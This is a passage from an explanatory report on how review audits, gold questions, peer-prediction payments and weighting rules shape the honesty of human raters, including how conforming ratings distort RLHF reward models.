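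This was a substantial change. Suppose 30% of readers find a comment insightful and a moderator who is one of them raises it. Under the old question, a reader who disliked the comment could still call the moderator's choice reasonable. Under the new one, the other 70% would press minus. If those answers affected the moderator's karma, meta-moderation would measure agreement, and moderators would do best by guessing the majority's taste. The journal entry doesn't explain how much the answers affected karma.

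Slashdot's help pages still describe the older version of meta-moderation. *Moderation and Metamoderation* says that only the oldest 92.5% of accounts can meta-moderate. It advises them to mark an "Insightful" moderation as fair even if they would have preferred "Informative", since both raise a comment's score by one point. According to *Karma, Thresholds, Abuse, etc*, meta-moderation can still change a moderator's karma.

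### Why did Stack Exchange start testing its reviewers?

Stack Exchange members with enough reputation can work through review queues, which are lists of posts that need a decision. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) describes one queue, where reviewers decide whether to accept edits that other members suggest.

The sites gave badges to people who completed many reviews, and some members, whom others called robo-reviewers, responded by approving everything. A proposal called *First Post / Late Answer Robo-Review Solutions* complained that they pressed "no action needed" to finish as fast as possible. It suggested that badges should count only reviews in which the reviewer had acted on the post. But that would have given reviewers who wanted badges a reason to find fault with good posts.

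Hasty reviewers could also outvote careful ones. Another member pointed out in *change edit approval threshold to approve − reject ≥ n* that a bad edit might collect two quick approvals before anyone had read it properly, and would then need only one more. The member proposed that Stack Overflow require a three-vote lead to approve or reject an edit. Suppose 30% of reviewers approve everything and the rest would reject a particular bad edit. If the first side to get three votes wins, the edit gets through about 16% of the time. Requiring a three-vote lead would reduce this to about 7%, but would increase the average number of reviews per decision from 3.9 to 6.4.

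By November 2012, Stack Exchange was testing its reviewers by mixing audits into the review queues. These audits work like the gold questions in paid crowdwork. According to Stack Exchange, an audit might be a deleted post known to be terrible, or a post with many upvotes and no downvotes. For suggested edits, the software inserts random words that look plausible at first glance but make no sense. A reviewer who fails gets a warning, and repeated failures lead to a suspension from reviewing.

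### Did the audits stop careless reviewing?

The audits probably stopped a lot of the careless reviewing. A participant in the site's discussions wrote in 2014 that almost everyone who was reviewing carelessly for badges had quit or improved after running into the audits, and that people who had approved every suggested edit came back from suspensions as good reviewers. The participant also said members were still finding spam that reviewers had approved in the month or so after the badges were introduced but before the audits were. But the participant strongly supported the audits and gave no error rates from before and after them.

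The early penalties were too weak to stop some reviewers. Between February and July 2013, one reviewer received nine two-day suspensions and one 30-day suspension but kept failing. Stack Exchange then made repeat suspensions longer. Yaakov Ellis (2020), a Stack Exchange employee, described the rule in force since 2016. The first suspension lasts two days. If another starts within 30 days of the last one ending, it is twice as long as the last. If it starts later than that, it is half as long.

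Some reviewers could also spot the audits. Stack Exchange doesn't mind if they do so by reading the post closely, since that is what it wants from reviewers. But according to *Why are review audits so slow?*, a 2014 discussion, audits took longer to load than ordinary posts. A moderator conceded that someone could approve everything until they noticed a delay, and then pay attention. The moderator called the system flawed but marginally better than nothing.

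Even audits that nobody can recognise miss some bad reviewers. Seth Johnson wrote in a note on moderators' tools that audits catch people who do the same thing to every post, but not people who read the posts and regularly make bad decisions. Some of these reviewers leave almost everything alone, while others want to close or delete acceptable posts. They pass because the audits use clear cases, and they make their mistakes on less obvious ones.

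### What happened to honest reviewers who failed?

Some people stopped reviewing. In the comments on Stack Exchange's explanation, one person said they had tried to be a good citizen by clearing the review list whenever it appeared, but gave up after one or two "stupid and condescending responses a day". Another failed after pressing the "Close" button just to see why others wanted to close the question. A third saw that a bad answer had already been deleted and failed for saying that no action was needed.

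The software chooses audits automatically, so it sometimes picks posts for which the expected verdict is wrong. It also disguises audits by showing the vote count as zero and hiding the author. An observant reviewer may then mistake a popular old post for a new copy of itself, mark it as a duplicate and fail the audit.

On the network's Server Fault site, the moderator Chris S reported that most audits had high pass rates but more than half of reviewers failed in some areas. Chris S thought many of those posts could have gone either way. In several queues, the "correct" answer was whatever a moderator had done, and Chris S admitted that moderators can be fickle. Reviewers on those queues had a reason to learn the moderators' preferences, just as paid raters have a reason to learn a grader's.

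The penalties are hardest on people who review a lot. According to a discussion of Ellis's post, reviewers are suspended after three failed audits in 30 days, or after one in the 30 days following an earlier suspension. Suppose 5% of reviews are audits and an honest reviewer fails 5% of those. Someone who does 100 reviews in a month has about a 0.1% chance of failing three audits, while someone who does 600 has a 19% chance. If the second person is suspended and returns to the same pace, the chance of another suspension within 30 days is 79%.

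In *Should we game the audit system?* (2014), a Server Fault reviewer asked whether it was true that no number of passed audits could make up for a failed one. Chris S confirmed that it was, and the reviewer concluded that the best thing to do with a suspected audit was to skip it. By counting failures rather than the share of audits failed, the site led an attentive reviewer to rate strategically.

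### Can paid workers grade one another?

In *Crowd Guilds*, Whiting and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers review and critique one another's work and decide who reached each public level, such as Level 2 or Level 3. They built the system on Daemo, an open-source marketplace for online tasks, and designed it with people from Mechanical Turk's worker forums. One result of the workers' requests for design changes was that they got paid for assessing their peers.

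Workers and assessors did not know each other's identities during the assessments. In a two-week field experiment, the guild's levels matched workers' true quality more closely than an ordinary marketplace's reputation scores did. This is the best evidence that workers can grade others who do the same job, in contrast to buyers, who give inflated ratings.

However, the experiment compared the whole system with no system, so it can't show whether the improvement came from hiding names, paying the assessors or using people who knew the work. Two weeks also gave workers little time to form alliances. If higher levels bring better-paid tasks, members of a lasting guild might promote friends or hold back newcomers who would compete with them. And a worker's true quality is easier to establish on tasks with clear standards than on comparisons of chatbot answers.

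### Who checks the second layer?

Reviewers can be as careless as the people they check. Suppose raters and reviewers each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If reviewers judge independently, they will approve a wrong rating on only 4% of questions. If they approve half of the ratings without reading them, this rises to 12%. A third layer would have the same problem, so adding layers won't help much unless something makes people judge independently.

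Assigning reviews at random makes trading favours difficult. If ten friends belong to a pool of 1,000 reviewers, the chance that one friend's work goes to another is 0.9%. If reviewers choose what to check, that chance can be 100%. Slashdot assigned reviews to meta-moderators at random, but nobody compared random assignment with letting them choose. Random assignment also does nothing about reviewers who approve everything or who share the majority's taste.

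Hiding names protects people from grudges and makes it even harder to do favours, but a reviewer who sees the first rating can still copy it. Slashdot's meta-moderators always saw what the moderator had decided. On Stack Exchange, one member argued that reviewers shouldn't look at earlier votes, because a consensus means little if everyone follows the first person. Another replied that a vote to close a question as a duplicate includes a link to the older question, which a reviewer needs to judge the vote. A company could resolve this by asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the rater's answer and reasons. It could also measure copying by showing the rater's choice to a random half of the reviewers. If reviewers who saw the choice agreed with raters 85% of the time and the others did so 75% of the time, seeing it had raised agreement by ten percentage points.

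Appeals can correct unfair penalties. Stack Exchange members can dispute an audit in public, other members can vote to fix the post's status, and moderators can shorten or lift a suspension. There seem to be no published figures on how often appeals succeed. Appeals also correct mistakes in only one direction, because nobody appeals when a reviewer approves careless work. If raters lose nothing by appealing and reviewers find disputes unpleasant, reviewers may learn to approve everything.

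Experts can find out whether the second layer is working by checking a small sample. If they recheck 400 randomly chosen decisions and find that 10% are wrong, the true figure is probably between 7% and 13%, whether the project has made ten thousand decisions or ten million. Chris S similarly graded audits by hand on Server Fault, and first wrote that reviewers passed more than 90% of the time by that standard, although the software had failed more than half of them. Chris S later removed this figure from the post, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests how much a faulty answer key can distort a reviewer's record.

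Grading each reviewer takes far more expert work. Suppose good reviewers are wrong 5% of the time and poor ones 20% of the time. If experts check 30 decisions by each person and the company removes anyone with more than three mistakes, it will remove 88% of the poor reviewers and 6% of the good ones. Grading 1,000 reviewers this way takes 30,000 expert checks. The method also assumes that the experts are right, which is reasonable for factual errors but doubtful for taste. On questions of taste, the company could have several experts answer separately and exclude any question they disagree on from the reviewers' scores.

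## Can a scoring rule make honest rating the best strategy?

A scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy if a reliable answer exists or will become available later. Without one, the known rules work only when raters hold certain beliefs about one another. In the best-known experiment, one of these rules made workers less truthful. A rule can also make people honest about the wrong thing, such as their guess at what customers like instead of their own opinion.

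### What does a pass mark reward?

A company can see a rater's choices but not how much thought went into them. Economists call this unseen effort a hidden action. In Liu and colleagues' model, the rater chooses what share of comparisons to judge carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The company announces in advance how pay will depend on its checks of some of the answers. The rater then picks the share that best balances pay against effort, and the company designs the contract with that choice in mind.

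Suppose the check has 20 gold questions, and a rater who gets at least 17 right earns a $5 bonus. The next table compares this check with a longer one with the same 85% pass mark.

| Rater's accuracy | Chance of getting 17 of 20 | Chance of getting 85 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 23% | 1% |
| 90% | 87% | 96% |
| 95% | 98% | over 99% |

On the short test, almost a quarter of raters who are right only 75% of the time earn the bonus, and 13% of those who are right 90% of the time miss it. Both errors are less common on the long test, but good raters also have less reason to improve, because going from 90% to 95% accuracy adds only 20 cents to their expected bonus, compared with 59 cents on the short test.

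*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by the same four researchers and a colleague, shows that this happens generally. With more gold questions, raters can safely let their effort fall closer to the pass mark. The chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with the length of the test if raters' effort were fixed, but it falls much more slowly because they adjust. The company can raise the pass mark, but raters will then settle just above the new one.

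Much of the difficulty arises because raters dislike risk. Liu and colleagues show that if raters cared only about their average pay, a company could get the ideal effort from a single check by paying enough for a correct answer. A rater who depends on the income also cares about the risk of earning less through bad luck, so the company must either pay extra to compensate for that risk or check more answers.

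### Which gold questions work best?

The golden-questions paper gives two rules for golden questions. The answer should be nearly certain, so that a wrong choice indicates carelessness rather than taste, and the question should look like all the others.

To find such questions, the researchers use a reward model. If it estimates that people would prefer answer A with probability p, the certainty of the comparison is

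2 × |p − 1/2|

This is 0 for an even split and 0.9 when p is 95%. The company takes the comparisons with the highest certainty and asks experts to remove any bad ones. On most of the six datasets the researchers tried, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons. They recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred gold questions.

Few people disagree about the answers to these questions, so they put little pressure on honest dissenters. But the two rules conflict, because a comparison with an obvious winner is easy to spot in a job full of close calls.

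The researchers tested their method on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot responses and judged which response in each pair was safer. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half of the people, the gold questions looked like the others, while the other half saw the same two questions with a sentence telling them which response to pick.

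| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, for people who passed | For people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated careful people from careless ones somewhat better, but with 45 people in each half, a difference this small could easily be chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Because the other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, the results don't show how people would rate matters of taste.

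### Can a company check raters against themselves?

On matters of taste, agreement with an expert is a weak test of whether a rater is careful. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two answers, and both the rater and the expert are typical of the public. They will agree only 58% of the time if the rater is careful, and 50% if the rater flips a coin. Liu and colleagues calculated that on three of four real preference datasets, a company would need to check between 100 and 500 answers per rater to tell careful raters from careless ones reliably. They assumed that the expert knew exactly how popular each answer was, so with a real expert the company would need to check even more.

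One proposal is to show raters some of the same pairs twice. A careful rater might give the same answer 95% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin would do so 50% of the time. Honest raters with unusual tastes do as well on this test as anyone else, so it is much fairer to them than a score based on agreement with other raters.

However, a rater who always picks the longer answer, or whichever answer the reviewers seem to like, would have a perfect record. Although the check gives raters no reason to conform, it can't detect those who do. Liu and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility because its careless raters answer at random.

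Both methods require raters to understand how effort affects their chance of a bonus, and gold questions also require them to trust the answer key, but neither method requires them to guess what other raters think. Companies have long used gold questions, but neither paper reports that an AI company has adopted its contracts. The work on repeated pairs relies on existing datasets and simulations.

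### How does peer prediction work?

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a way to pay for honest reports without an answer key in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Their method, peer prediction, turns each rater's report into a forecast of what another rater will report, and pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast is. It uses a proper scoring rule, which is a formula under which people expect the highest score when they state the probability they really believe. One such formula is

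score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

The forecast is a probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose two raters must each say whether a chatbot's answer is condescending. A rater who finds it condescending thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will too. A rater who doesn't find it condescending puts that chance at 10%. The company knows both figures, so it enters a forecast of 40% for anyone who reports "condescending" and 10% for anyone who reports "not". If each point of score is worth a dollar, the payments are:

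| Report | If the other says "condescending" | If the other says "not" | Average for a rater who found it condescending | Average for a rater who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Condescending" | $0.64 | $0.84 | $0.76 | $0.82 |
| "Not" | $0.19 | $0.99 | $0.67 | $0.91 |

As long as the other rater is honest, honesty pays nine cents more on average, whether or not a rater found the answer condescending. Under an agreement score, a rater who found it condescending would do better to hide it, because the other rater will probably disagree. Peer prediction corrects for this by making a match on the rarer report worth more. If the other rater says "condescending", saying the same earns 45 cents more than saying "not", while matching a report of "not" earns only 15 cents more.

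The correction depends on the company knowing what raters believe. Suppose a rater finds the answer condescending but expects only a 20% chance that the other rater will agree. Honesty would pay 80 cents on average and lying 83 cents. In this example, honesty pays at least as much as lying only if the rater puts the chance at 25% or more. That is a lower bar than the 50% an agreement score requires, but a company would have to work out such figures for every kind of question, and raters would have to agree with them.

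### Why might everyone give the same answer?

If both raters in the example always say "not", each earns 99 cents without reading anything. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither rater can earn more by changing strategy alone. Switching to "condescending" would pay 84 cents. Honest rating is also an equilibrium, but it pays only 89 cents on average.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that early peer prediction methods commonly had equilibria in which the reports contained no information and raters earned more than they would by being honest. The scoring formula can guarantee that a rater does well by being honest when the others are honest, but it can't guarantee that raters will expect each other to be honest.

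In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao and colleagues ran an experiment with Mechanical Turk workers. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, the researchers kept the game very simple, showing workers how much they could earn without explaining the mathematics or purpose of the payments. Over many rounds, the workers soon began to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid more.

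*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that workers in a comparison group, who got a fixed payment whatever they reported, told the truth more often than those paid by peer prediction. The payments meant to encourage honesty had therefore reduced it.

Raters in AI training might coordinate more slowly, especially if they have a different partner each time and don't see what each answer would pay. But telling the truth in this game took hardly any effort, so workers on fixed pay had no reason to lie. A rater who has to read two long answers could save a lot of time by guessing. Fixed pay would probably do worse on such work than it did in the experiment, and raters would be even more tempted to agree on an answer they can give without reading.

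There is little other evidence from real workers. The 2024 survey also discusses a 2020 attempt to use peer prediction for long-term forecasts, but finds it unconvincing. The average forecast was worse than random guessing in every group of Mechanical Turk workers.

### Can other payments prevent this?

Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) does not require the company to know what raters believe. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of raters will give each answer. An answer then earns

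log(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose 30% of raters call a chatbot's answer condescending, while the average prediction was 15%. Those raters score log(30/15), or 0.69. The other 70% say it isn't condescending, and the average prediction for that answer was 80%, so they score log(70/80), or −0.13. (Prelec uses geometric averages, so the two average predictions don't have to add up to 100%.) Raters also get a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

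The method rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted, even if most raters disagree with them. People who hold an opinion usually expect more support for it than others do, so each rater should expect their own opinion to be more common than predicted. Prelec proved that no other equilibrium gives raters a higher average score for their answers than the honest one.

The proof assumes a very large group of raters who start with the same beliefs, update them correctly and draw the same conclusions if they hold the same opinion. Raters who have read different forums or worked on different projects may not meet these assumptions. Shaw, Horton and Chen included a version of the truth serum among the fourteen ways of motivating workers they compared, but they tested it only on questions with right answers.

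In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh instead compare raters on several tasks, which lets the company subtract the agreement that would occur anyway. In the simplest version, two raters each earn a dollar if they agree on a shared task and lose a dollar if one rater's answer to a second task matches the other's answer to a third. Two raters who always say "not" therefore earn nothing overall.

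In the earlier example, about one rater in seven would find a typical answer condescending. A rater who finds it condescending expects to gain 26 cents by saying so and to lose 26 cents by hiding it, because two raters seldom both report condescension by chance. A rater who doesn't find it condescending gains about four cents by being honest and loses about four cents by lying. These incentives require each rater to think that another rater is more likely than usual to share their view of the current task. The tasks must also be similar enough for chance agreement on one to be a fair guide to the others.

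Raters could still coordinate on something other than their opinions, a problem that *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* also mentions. With chatbot answers, length is an obvious choice. Suppose each comparison splits people 70 to 30, and the more popular answer is shown first in half of them. Two honest raters would agree on 58% of shared tasks and match by chance on 50% of the others, earning eight cents on average. Two raters who always pick the longer answer, which is quicker than reading, would agree on every shared task and match on about half of the others, earning 50 cents.

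A company can also penalise raters whose answers are suspiciously uniform. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a warning signal that rises when all workers give the same answer to every task, and sets the workers' scores to zero if the signal gets too high. This removes the reward for the crudest kind of coordination, but it would not catch raters who follow a rule such as judging by length, because their answers vary from task to task.

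There appears to be no public account of an AI company using peer prediction, the truth serum or the multi-task method to pay the people who rate its models.

### Can changing weights keep forecasters honest?

A company that learns the right answer after collecting ratings can use it to adjust each rater's weight in the next round. Online forecasting works the same way. The news site FiveThirtyEight combined political polls and gave more weight to pollsters who had been accurate before. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, asked whether forecasters who want more weight will still say what they believe.

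Whether honest rating is the best strategy depends on how the company measures error. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening. Once the outcome is known, the company multiplies the forecaster's weight by 1 − 0.4 × error, where error is either the distance between the forecast and the outcome or the square of that distance.

| Forecast | Average multiplier, using distance | Average multiplier, using squared distance |
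|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 60% (honest) | 0.808 | 0.904 |
| 100% | 0.840 | 0.840 |

If the company scores forecasters by the distance between their forecast and the outcome, they do best by claiming certainty. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give an example with two forecasters, one who thinks an event has a 49% chance of happening and one who is certain it will happen. Together, their beliefs clearly favour the event, but the first forecaster will report 0%, so the company will see a tie.

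Squared distance is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best by reporting honestly. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that a system that multiplies forecasters' weights encourages honesty only if the multiplier is a proper scoring rule. They also show that a group of forecasters who share their weight can't gain by lying together. The outcome comes from outside the group, whereas colluders in peer prediction can change the answer that determines their pay.

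A company that measures error by distance rather than squared distance gets a weaker guarantee when it has to give forecasters a reason to be honest. If forecasters are honest anyway, the standard method, which picks the side with more weight, makes at most about twice the best forecaster's error. If they report strategically to gain weight, it can make four times the best forecaster's error. Roughgarden and Schrijvers looked for methods of this kind that make honesty the forecasters' best strategy, and the best one they found limits the error to 3.4 times.

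Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, designed their rules using ideas from betting schemes. Each forecaster in effect stakes some influence on every forecast, and those with above-average errors lose influence to those with below-average errors. They proved that forecasters who think only about the next round do best by being honest, and that the combined forecast eventually does about as well as the best single forecaster. On data from FiveThirtyEight, their methods performed about as well as standard ones that don't encourage honesty.

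Some standard methods fail to make honesty the best strategy even when they use squared distance. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains that honesty is best if the new weight is a straight-line function of the error, because forecasters then maximize their average weight by minimizing their average error. Hedge, a popular method, instead multiplies the weight by e to the power of −η × error, where η is the learning rate. This curve takes away less weight for large errors than a straight line would. At a learning rate of 1, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely does best by reporting about 90%. At 0.1, the best report is about 81%, so the incentive to exaggerate is much smaller when weights change slowly.

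People who think several rounds ahead are harder to keep honest, because today's forecast may affect what others do later. Freeman and colleagues found a rule that would keep such people honest and performed well in tests, but they had no proof that it would always perform well. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) provides guarantees of both honesty and good performance. Its proof assumes that a forecaster's beliefs about one event don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Raters may not meet this condition, because they often learn from earlier verdicts.

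### Would these weights work for people who rate chatbots?

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, applied this idea to language models. In each round, raters give the probability that one answer is better than another. The company trains the model on the weighted average, releases it and later learns from customers which answer was really preferred. It then updates each rater's weight:

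new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Roughgarden and Schrijvers describe the same kind of rule, which rewards honest reporting. For N raters and T rounds, Hao and Duan set α to (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), which is about 0.12 for five raters and 100 rounds. A rater with an average squared error of 0.10 would then end with about six times the weight of a rater with an error of 0.25.

They prove that honesty maximises a rater's total weight and that the combined rating eventually does about as well as the best single rater. The proof assumes that raters treat their own preference as the probability that customers will prefer the same answer. That works for a rater trying to predict the market, but not for one with unusual tastes. Suppose a rater strongly prefers a blunt answer and expects only 30% of customers to agree. Reporting 100% would give an average squared error of 0.70,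 while reporting 30% would give 0.21. The rater therefore gains influence by reporting a forecast of customers' preferences instead of his or her own preference.

This might suit a company that wants to please customers, but if the company learned their preferences from thumbs-up clicks, it would also be paying raters to predict those clicks, including any bias toward flattery. The method also requires raters to give probabilities. If they can only choose A or B, they get the best squared-error score by picking the more likely winner, just as they would with an agreement score.

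Hao and Duan also assume that raters want weight for its own sake. Some raters may instead want to push the model toward their views, which is the problem that work on strategyproof training addresses. Such raters could still exaggerate in the last round, when they no longer need the weight.

In the 2024 simulations, computer-generated raters judged summaries of Reddit posts. The combined rating kept getting closer to the best rater's, whereas the average and the median each left a lasting gap. The simulations show that the update rule can find accurate raters, but because no people took part, they don't show whether it makes people rate honestly.

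A follow-up paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), shows that a sensible-looking rule can reward dishonest ratings. Suppose a company gives a rater full weight for being within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight for being within 0.5, and none otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 60% gets an average weight of 0.3 by reporting 60% and 0.6 by reporting 80%. The paper also proves that methods like Dawid and Skene's can reward raters for dishonestly joining the majority.

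The new paper makes some allowance for unreliable answers. If the company records the wrong outcome at most 10% of the time, a rater's best report moves by no more than ten percentage points. Someone who believes 90% would report 82% when exactly one outcome in ten is wrong. Newcomers can also overtake established raters, but it may take a long time. If a newcomer has an error of 0.10, and a veteran has an error of 0.25 but ten times the weight, the newcomer would need about 126 rounds to catch up with α at 0.12, as before. That is almost two and a half years if the company updates weights once a week.

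The biggest obstacle is finding out the right answer. Hao and Duan now apply their method to questions such as whether a road is congested, which a company can check against roadside sensors after a delay. They say this kind of verification is unavailable for generic tasks on sites like Mechanical Turk. The kindness of a condolence message would be just as hard to verify.

Their latest experiment doesn't test human raters either. Five radio receivers supplied estimates of whether a channel was busy, and the researchers used the combined estimates to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to answer "busy" or "idle". Their method did better than all the alternatives they tried, including the median and Hedge. Radio receivers don't misreport to improve their reputations, so the researchers had to simulate any strategic misreporting.

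## How much strategic rating reaches the trained model?

No public study appears to have measured this. In theory, whether raters misreport in the same direction matters more than how many misreport. Scattered mistakes mostly weaken what the reward model learns, whereas conformity makes it overestimate how much people agree. The effect is probably largest on tone, safety and other matters of judgement, because companies can use automatic checks to train skills such as mathematics and coding.

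### Why do shared errors survive averaging?

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and raters randomly click the answer they don't prefer one time in five. A then gets 56% of the ratings, so it still wins, but by less. Random errors like these can't change the winner unless raters make them more than half the time. More ratings also make the result depend less on luck. With 100 ratings, A's share could be ten percentage points too high or too low, but with 10,000 it will usually be within one point.

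More ratings don't help if the errors lean one way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write A's share of the ratings as

p + f × δ

Here p is A's share without any outside pressure, f is the fraction of ratings made under pressure, and δ is how much the pressure changes a rater's chance of choosing A. If 20% of ratings come from people under pressure, and the pressure makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, then A's share rises by three percentage points. The rise is the same whether the company collects a thousand ratings or a million. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk were writing about stress, but the formula applies equally to raters who worry about their scores.

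Raters who share a supplier, a guide and a manager may also make similar judgements, so each extra rater adds less information. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group. They provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This makes the result less precise but doesn't by itself favour either answer. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate chatbots.

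### How does a 60% majority become 80%?

Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer A, but half of the other 40% expect reviewers to favour A and so say they prefer A too. A then gets 80% of the ratings, which makes raters appear to agree more than they do. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds, so it grows from log(60/40), or 0.41, to log(80/20), or 1.39.

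The effect on the chatbot also depends on the penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. It then rescales the chances to add up to 100%. The last column of this table assumes the chatbot at first gave A and B equally often and λ is 0.5.

| Share of B's supporters who conform | Ratings for A | Reward gap | Chance that the chatbot gives A |
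|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 | 69% |
| A tenth | 64% | 0.58 | 76% |
| A quarter | 70% | 0.85 | 84% |
| Half | 80% | 1.39 | 94% |

If λ is 1, the chatbot reproduces the split in the ratings. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that people's preferences are weighted sums of fixed features, and that users ask the same mix of questions as in the training data. Standard RLHF then has the same average effect on people as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's label. The people who prefer B would get their way 20% of the time instead of 40%.

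If λ is only 0.1, the chatbot gives A more than 98% of the time even when every rater is honest, so conformity barely changes the result for this pair. It can still matter when A has a fault. Suppose A is gentler, B is more accurate, and the reward model adds one point for B's accuracy. With honest ratings, A's gentleness adds only 0.41 points, so B scores higher, but conformity raises that to 1.39 points and puts A ahead.

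A small shift in ratings matters most when opinion is evenly divided. If conformity raises a style's share of the ratings from 50% to 53%, the reward gap is only 0.12, but with λ at 0.1 the chatbot would use that style about 77% of the time. Raters may also misjudge what is popular. If 60% of raters prefer A, but half of them wrongly think that reviewers want B and report B, only 30% of the ratings favour A, and training steers the chatbot towards the less popular answer.

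The usual test of a reward model, which measures how often the model correctly predicts ratings it didn't see in training, would not reveal any of this. In the first example, a model that always chose A would be right 60% of the time if raters were honest and 80% of the time if half of the minority conformed, so conformity would make the model look better.

### Can one rater steer a model?

Kleine Buening and colleagues studied methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately and then combine them. They proved that with these methods, one strategic rater can, in the worst case, cause "arbitrarily large misalignment" with what raters as a group want. Raters who are torn between two kinds of answer can exaggerate by always choosing the same kind.

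One of their examples has two raters and two features, which could be detail and warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the company trains the model to give A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their reports on warmth cancel out, and the company chooses B because it has more detail. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

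Making the system strategyproof, so that nobody can gain by misreporting, can make the trained policy worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any strategyproof method must in the worst case do k times worse than the best policy. With ten raters, it might deliver only a tenth of the possible benefit. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater works badly if the other nine want the opposite, and two fixed options may both be poor.

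Real disagreements may be less extreme. Wojtowicz and colleagues took a strategyproof method that gives every rater an equal chance of deciding each question and tested it on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The method lost only a limited share of the possible benefit. It does badly when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite.

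It is also unclear how much ordinary RLHF rewards this kind of steering. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, raters can't gain by misreporting if honest raters always choose the answer they prefer, because each can cast only one vote on a pair. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work in which raters can gain by misreporting once they understand how the company combines their ratings. For example, a rater who wants answer A to win might rank a poor answer above A's closest rival. Few contractors are likely to know enough about the training to plan this.

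### Would taking the median help?

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that uses medians to limit the effect of exaggeration. It estimates how much each rater values each feature from that rater's comparisons, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. It then takes the median value for each feature and trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians that fit the data. Suppose five raters value warmth at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last rater claims to value it at 50, the average rises from 3 to 12, but the median stays at 3.

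The guarantees depend on several conditions:

- Each rater's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features.
- The company must be able to adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently.
- Each rater must judge enough varied comparisons to reveal what that person values.
- The raters must be representative of the people the model serves.

Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof. The limit on what a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so halving that limit takes four times as many comparisons. Adding raters makes the median a better guide to the average preference, but it also increases another source of error unless each rater judges more comparisons, four times as many if the number of raters doubles.

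All of this assumes that raters care about what the model learns. A contractor who wants to stay on a project may not, and would conform even under the median method if reviewers reward conformity. One person trying to steer the model might contribute only a small share of a large project's ratings, but scoring raters gives thousands of people the same reason to shift their ratings in the same direction.

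The median can stay the same even when some raters conform. Suppose five raters value gentleness at −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. If the two who dislike it go along with the majority and report 1, the average rises from 0.6 to 1.6, but the median remains 1. If instead the raters at 1 and 2 wrongly think that reviewers dislike gentleness and report −1, the median falls to −1. Using the median therefore works better when raters join the real majority than when they follow a mistaken idea of what reviewers want.

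### How many false ratings can a reward model absorb?

A reward model trained on data with many random labeling errors can still do well on the usual test, accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two small reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. Reversing 10% reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger one.

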